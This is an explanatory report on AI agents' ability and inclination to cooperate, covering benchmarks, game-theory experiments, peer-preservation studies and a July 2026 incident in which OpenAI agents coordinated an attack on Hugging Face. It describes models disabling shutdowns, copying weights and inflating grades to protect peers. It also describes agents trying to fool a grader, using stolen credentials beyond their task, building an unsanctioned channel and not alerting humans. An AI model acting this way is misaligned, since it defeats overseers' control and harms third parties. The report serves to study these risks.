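Researchers can also run cooperation experiments on AI agents, here meaning language models that use tools such as file editors and work through a task in many steps. Some experiments test whether agents are able to work together, which any joint plan would require. Others test whether they are inclined to, and whether they favour other AI systems over people. Ability and inclination don't always go together, since agents that are loyal to each other might still work together badly, and agents that work together well might still report a plot.

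### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 652 tasks to test whether two agents can share a programming job. Each task is to add two new features to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same or connected lines of code. Each agent sees only its own feature and edits its own copy of the program, though it can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also adds both features by itself.

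| Model | One agent doing both jobs | Two agents doing one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two best models succeeded over 40% less often in pairs than alone. On a subset of 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

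The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because two agents could agree on which lines each would edit and still write code that didn't fit together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning and went ahead anyway.

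Khatua's team read 50 failed attempts. They attributed 42% to agents that acted as if their partner weren't doing what it had said it was doing, 32% to promises that an agent broke or that its partner couldn't check, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. They suspect that training is partly to blame because it teaches models to doubt claims they can't verify. That is sensible when a user may be lying but unhelpful when a partner is working honestly on a separate copy. If they are right, AIs may find it hard to trust each other even when neither has a reason to cheat.

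In a version of the paper for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for the agents. So the agents' difficulty didn't come simply from splitting the work. People coordinated better on this kind of job, at least compared with the models of late 2025.

### What changed with later models

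The original scores are probably too low, since *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. But two agents still did worse than one when the test used a newer model. On 47 tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, while an ordinary pair solved 13.

Du's team then gave the pair a way to make rules. Agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as a review before anyone changes shared code, and software enforces it if the agents adopt it. Pairs that could make rules solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 26 for a single agent. That difference is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the pairs no longer did worse.

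The rules also helped agents that hadn't written them. In a separate test with larger teams, new members scored 25% without inherited rules, 35% when they could read the rules, and 41% when software also enforced them. AI agents, like humans, can therefore benefit from institutions that outlast their members. However, Du's team supplied the enforcement software. AIs plotting against their owners would have to build their own and keep it hidden.

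*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tests the separate effects of messages, shared information and taking turns. Two agents received requests from different developers who might not know about each other. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious solutions clash, but a careful programmer can satisfy both requests. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other might want it in descending order. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

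| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two work at once and know a partner exists | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with the best of four messaging methods | 32% | 77% |
| The same, but each can also read the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| The second starts after the first has finished | 54% | 77% |

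Six other combinations of models and software showed the same large drop on contradictory tasks. Agents that could send messages usually raised the right topics, but they read messages too late, or each left the merging to the other. When agents took turns, the second overwrote the first's work in 15% of handovers. This rose to 30% when the second agent could see the history of earlier edits, apparently because it often mistook the first agent's edits for failed attempts at its own task.

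Opus 4.8 could therefore do most of this work in a pair once each agent knew exactly what the other wanted, although some agents given both requests may have done both jobs themselves. Strong models are also getting better at working in larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning physical tasks, average success fell only from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, and the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

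Coding is also an unusually strict test of cooperation, since one wrong variable name can ruin the result. Some harmful joint actions could succeed despite many more mistakes. If a hundred agents each tried to copy themselves out of a company, they wouldn't all have to succeed, or use compatible methods.

### Making the same choice without talking

Closely monitored AIs might have to act together without exchanging messages. People sometimes manage this by choosing an option that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 will often say 1, 50 or 100.

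Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. For example, if six of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 47%.

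When told only to pick an answer, the models in the main analysis matched each other more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Telling them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes the models reasoned at length and then took the first option on a randomly ordered list.

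Models from the same family matched substantially better than mixed groups. This supports Carlsmith's worry that similar systems might seek power during the same period without agreeing to. But these models knew that they were supposed to match, and they chose from a short list of answers. AIs waiting for the right moment to rebel would have to recognise that moment and guess that others were waiting for it.

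### Cooperation, betrayal and price fixing

These tests gave the agents a common goal, whereas a prisoner's dilemma rewards each player for betraying the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a one-round version of the game. Eight of them betrayed the other player essentially every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

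The researchers then told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, from 0% to 100%. Six models always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and each reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always betrayed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at 80% similarity, but in none at higher levels.

Self-interest can explain the switch. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gets 3,000 for peace and 1,000 for war, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Suppose an AI thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *b*, and will otherwise attack regardless. Holding back is then worth 3,000*b* and attacking is worth 1,000, so the AI should hold back if *b* is above one third. If it instead thinks the other will otherwise make the opposite choice, holding back is still worth 3,000*b*, but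 attacking is worth 1,000*b* + 5,000(1 − *b*), so it should hold back only if *b* is above about 71%.

The models' written reasoning fits this account. They nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, which suggests that they mostly look after themselves. The experiment also shows that some current models are already affected by the reasoning Ruthenis attributed to superintelligences, in which each treats its own decision as evidence about the others. But they may apply it badly. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a dishonest partner could easily exploit them.

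Models can appear much more cooperative in repeated games. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 29% when partners changed. Most models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round. Forming an alliance is a different skill, because an ally has to distinguish members from outsiders and punish traitors, which a player that cooperates with everybody doesn't do.

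AIs can also harm people by cooperating even when they have no loyalty to each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Each agent was serving its own firm at the customers' expense, as human managers do when they avoid a price war.

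### Protecting other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to showing loyalty among AIs. Peer preservation means that an AI model disobeys its instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down or deleted. The researchers placed a model in a fictional company and gave it a routine job, such as grading another AI's work or clearing files from a server. If it did the job faithfully, the other AI would fail its assessment or have its weights deleted. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. It learned from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory how well the two AIs had worked together before.

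All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI. Five were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Some inflated the other AI's grades, disabled its shutdown, copied its weights elsewhere, or behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

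The models also protected partners with a history of hostile or unhelpful behaviour, though much less often than trusted ones. An AI that was only repaying favours would have no reason to do this. Most models also protected themselves more when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't.

Not every model behaves this way. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing on moral grounds, and complying fully.

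A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the original models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and partner. Models again protected trusted partners more in most scenarios, but the rates were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one version of one model in one scenario.

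The prompts may also have invited the behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves, and that the scheming almost vanished without instructions stressing the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But according to the replication, the models received a summary of the relationship that included a trust score out of ten, 9.5 for a good partner and 2.1 for a bad one. That summary may have suggested that the relationship was supposed to matter.

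### Do agents prefer AI partners to people?

In a blog post quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Potter's team suggested that the cause could be either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something resembling AI solidarity. If it were solidarity, we would expect models to protect an AI more than a human in the same position. The replication tested this by replacing the AI with an employee who would be fired after a low grade. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the AI and the person.

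This is good evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, although the experiment could have missed a small difference. It is less reassuring about using one AI to check another, because an inflated grade does the same damage whether it comes from solidarity or kindness. Davidson's hope that one misaligned AI would inform on the rest also looks weaker if models are reluctant to get anyone into trouble. Neither version makes a model sacrifice a person to save an AI. Potter's team has since made a separate test of that harder choice.

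*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents favour their own group over another. The researchers put 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them and had each agent divide points between two recipients, so that giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. When both groups consisted of AIs, agents favoured their own group, as people do in similar experiments. When the researchers described the other group as human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose nearly equal splits.

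So a group label was enough to set AIs against each other, but not against people, as long as the agents believed those people were human. When they weren't sure, they could still favour their own group. Online, an agent often can't be sure, and an AI that wanted other agents as allies would have a reason to tell them that the people on the other side were bots.

People seem willing to cooperate with AI partners too. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot. One exchange of messages before the game raised their cooperation from 49% to 84%, and people who could talk to their partner cooperated with the chatbot no less than with another person. This makes alliances between people and AIs more plausible, including alliances against other people.

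### From pairs of agents to "the AIs"

Many of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, so they provide little evidence about AIs from rival companies. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for example, covers five commercial models but never pairs two different ones, and each agent is told outright that it is cooperative or selfish. *Collaboration Gap* (2026), by contrast, tested 32 models on solving mazes alone, with a copy and with a different model. Many that did well alone did much worse when they had to collaborate.

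Cooperation based on similarity also becomes harder in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found this in a game with more than two players, and their mathematics suggests why. Suppose *n* agents reason in the way they describe, and each thinks that any other would follow its change of plan with probability *b*. Once they settle on a common strategy, each agent's shortfall from the best common result is at most a fraction

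1 − bⁿ⁻¹

of the range between its best and worst payoffs. If *b* is 95%, two agents can fall short by at most 5% of that range. For 20 agents, the number in Yudkowsky's example, the limit rises to 62%. The larger group might still do well, but similarity alone guarantees much less.

The differences between models matter at least as much. In the shutdown experiments, some models secretly sabotaged the process, some objected openly, and at least one did as it was told. These differences would hinder a conspiracy that needed all the models, but not one that needed only copies of the most protective model. Gemini 3 Flash's results changed within months, so a survey of today's models might not describe their successors.

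Models may also behave differently when they suspect a scenario is invented, and a few staged decisions can't show what a large group would do over days of real work. Some evidence about that came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board and used it to help each other.

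## The OpenAI agents that worked together in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

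Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had been given an impossible task. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found the message board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

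Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they mistakenly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't found its answer in the intended way, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the grader. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers on the first night.

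The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the grader. After one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. It then disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently hadn't known about the attack.

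### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board started, its founder handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator. In its reasoning, it complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and it sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

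This agent was influential, but it didn't command the others. Most assignments came from elsewhere. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and this one soon seemed to lose interest in it. The attack grew because one agent posted a discovery and others saw a use for it, not because the group decided on it.

The agents developed rules as they went. An agent could "own" a shared file or tool, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of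 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

These agents were more organised than we would expect from the laboratory experiments with pairs of coding agents, and nobody gave them software to enforce their rules. They resembled a coalition more than a collective agent, because they could make joint plans but nothing bound an agent to follow one.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, leaving only the other agents to use the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. Many volunteers also thought they were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected the grader to fail them whatever they did.

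One poisoned agent still had a very large budget and worried about throwing away its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run a test, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A fellow agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and it apparently gave in.

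Such choices require some concern for the other agents, but not necessarily much. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, a test that ruins its run lowers that chance by only two percentage points, while the result might help hundreds of others. The agent that had invented one line of these experiments backed out of its own when it thought it had more to lose. It estimated that the test would be useful in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling its run. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes the altruism as "not absolute", since agents took risks that greatly helped the rest but not risks that helped only a little.

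Help that required less sacrifice was very common. Agents posted their discoveries for everyone, seldom asked for anything in return, and didn't seem to leave the shared work to others. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did worse, but they had to pay for each contribution with their own money.

### Duplication, conflict and refusal

The agents' cooperation was often clumsy. They repeated one another's work and ignored requests to hold off. One found that somebody had overwritten its files despite such a request, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. Another invited vetoes of a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Several agents seem to have crashed their own runs with experiments. The group never found a general way to fool the grader in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped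 the agents and how much distracted them.

A few agents had moral objections. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, a second vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's own report also describes some well-behaved agents, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

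No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to tell, although by then they had internet access and could have sent an email. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

This is a bad sign for Davidson's hope that one AI would inform on the rest. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to report the others, or their decisions were closely linked. But Davidson had in mind an AI that people had made an offer to, and nobody had promised these agents anything for informing or told them how to do it.

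The agents were also not a random sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found it. If there were 20,000, for example, the 1,200 would be 6% of them, and we can't assume the other 94% would have behaved the same way.

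### Near-copies with a common aim

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained the internal model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of another agent helped teach them to defer to one another. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that he was "not so surprised", because the whole industry is moving towards agents that collaborate.

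The agents' similarity probably helped them work together. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood messages that seemed far too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same model doing similar work. Patel says of such agents that "it's like one guy, really". But similar agents can also make the same mistake, as these did about the grader.

The agents had little reason to compete, because one agent could fool the grader without making it harder for the others. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour suggests that this common interest mattered more than loyalty, though an agent could have several reasons for joining.

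| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

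An AI classified these reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. But if the table is roughly right, most of these agents joined to get something they thought would help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

Copies can behave very differently when their aims conflict. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude agents to convert the same program into different programming languages, and the agents tried to shut one another down and sabotaged one another with malware. The July incident therefore supports Karnofsky's picture of many copies pursuing one plan much better than it supports Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligences with different goals would cooperate. It doesn't show what AIs from rival companies would do if one could gain by betraying another.

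There is slight evidence that different models cooperated. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board as the internal model. Cotra interprets OpenAI's report to mean that agents based on a third model later found the old messages and built on them. But all these models came from one company, and their aims didn't conflict.

### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), far more than the investigators could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that its analysis may make the agents look less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated,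 than they were. They didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove confidential details from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they note any omission important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, so they couldn't test whether the agents would have cooperated as much if given tasks they could solve, or without their training in collaboration.

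### How close was this to a takeover?

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra's view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will probably be able to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit newer models and tamper with the systems meant to catch them, while the company hands over more of its work to AI. By the time they controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its models.

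The 50% is a judgement of distance, not a probability, and it is hard to say what the remaining half consists of. In July the agents didn't gain lasting control of anything. Most of them stopped when their runs ended, and Hugging Face could lock out the others. Between 13 and 19 July, agents did gain full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that period. Cotra says OpenAI's report suggests the company noticed and shut the agents down quickly.

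The agents also weren't trying to defeat people. They hardly thought about people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting facts about the case. But she suspects that this was an accident of the situation. The agents planned around an automated grader because they had read that there would be one. She suspects they might have put the same effort into deceiving humans if they had read that humans would check their work, which is plausible but untested.

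Others object to accounts like Dwarkesh Patel's, which described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Rao, in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, contrasts such accounts with those of security sceptics, who see an ordinary failure involving poor isolation, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, argues that an agent swarm is better described as a "prompt management strategy", in which one program splits up a job and sends the parts to others. Newport later added a correction, because OpenAI had started many hundreds of these agents independently.

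The sceptics are right that better security could have prevented the attack. But poor security explains only how the agents were able to meet and break in, not why they shared their work, followed one another's rules and sometimes gave up their own chances. That behaviour is what matters for whether AIs could act as a side, and we can accept that it happened without believing that the agents had a civilisation or felt anything about one another.

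Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that he worries AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. The speed is hard to dispute, since dozens of agents with no prior contact were working together within hours. It is less clear that they coordinated better, because no group of people attempted the same thing, and the agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

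People often answer warnings about rogue AI by saying that humanity will have plenty of AI to defend it. Semafor says this idea got a real-world test and "came up short". The test was weak, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these evaluations, as Anderson notes. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped the swarm, but when the investigators later had it examine the transcripts, it produced a great deal of evidence against copies of itself, though they can't be sure what it left out.

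## How states, companies and voters have responded to AI risk

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were its own. The response is an imperfect test of whether a warning can bring people together, because the attack did little lasting damage and some of the responses had begun earlier. In 2025, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

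### The weeks after the attack

On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list from that evening has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives a later total of 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

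According to an early count quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers included many of the most senior researchers. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

The signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. Nate Soares objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it attracted more signatures. But the ambiguity also means the signatories might disagree about whether to use the tools once they had them.

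OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which took very little sacrifice. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice by putting its largest planned training run on hold, which it had done by 26 August, according to 80,000 Hours. But it released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, eight days later, so the pause didn't stop it from competing.

In Congress, politicians in both parties were alarmed but hadn't agreed on a plan. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees' letter and called for mandatory rules.

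### Why companies kept racing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives five conditions for this kind of problem: there are several independent actors, each can harm the others by pressing ahead, each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, all would do better if all held back, and nobody can easily enforce restraint.

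OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. According to Fortune (2026), he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules for all AI companies. But OpenAI had released Astra three days before he published the essay, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

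People within the companies also disagree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. But he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. A company that publicly asks for rules can also resist them in private. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

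An outsider can exploit such rivalry. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rejected a deal with the US Department of War over the military use of its AI. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on such uses. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", they wrote. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, their employers were reportedly negotiating to take the deal that Anthropic had refused. The employees wanted a united front but had no power to stop their companies from breaking it. The department was acting like the AI in Mohseni's model, which buys from whichever supplier asks for least.

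Antitrust law can also make it harder for companies to agree on a slowdown. It restricts many agreements between rivals because they often raise prices, as the price-fixing agents did in Fish's experiment. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for one. Some investors also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out, according to Platformer. They could be right about the motive even if a slowdown would make people safer.

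Coalitions also change with the issue. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing a possible ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft signed it and that OpenAI joined later. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had never advocated such a ban. Days later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side again in *Pacing the Frontier*.

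### Agreements and what holds them together

An agreement is easy to keep if nobody gains much by leaving it. The table compares the main agreements with an AI slowdown, which nobody has yet agreed to.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What binds them | What one of them could gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | A public promise with deadlines | Little now, but a faster release if an auditor found a serious fault |
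| Cryptography statement | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own interests and reputations | Very little |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | A diplomatic commitment | Very little, since either can keep silent without leaving |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Fines and limits on market access | Freedom from the rules, but at the cost of European customers |
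| Coordinated slowdown | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | A lead over everyone who slowed down |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

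Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as already a success. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products the same day.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies face no penalties for missing a date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. They will probably comply anyway, because they can easily afford an auditor and everyone can see whether they have hired one. The accord will be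 harder to keep if an auditor finds a dangerous fault in a company's model just before release, when a rival is about to release its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more closely over cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. Apparently nobody forced these competitors to cooperate. But neither would have gained by publishing an attack that could be used against its own systems and customers, so their cooperation doesn't show that either would give up a valuable lead.

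EU law has more force. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. But some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the testing in which the 2026 incidents occurred. A company might also accept a fine of that size if it thought breaking the rules would win a race worth far more.

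On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres nearly every time. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of fear of an AI takeover. But they show that people can obstruct AI development together for unrelated reasons. Still, a company that one town turns away can build in another that wants the tax revenue.

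### The United States and China

In 2026, the US and Chinese governments aimed much of their AI policy at holding each other back. A US rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are outside China. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting those already public through open-source releases. Neither measure requires a government to slow down its own companies.

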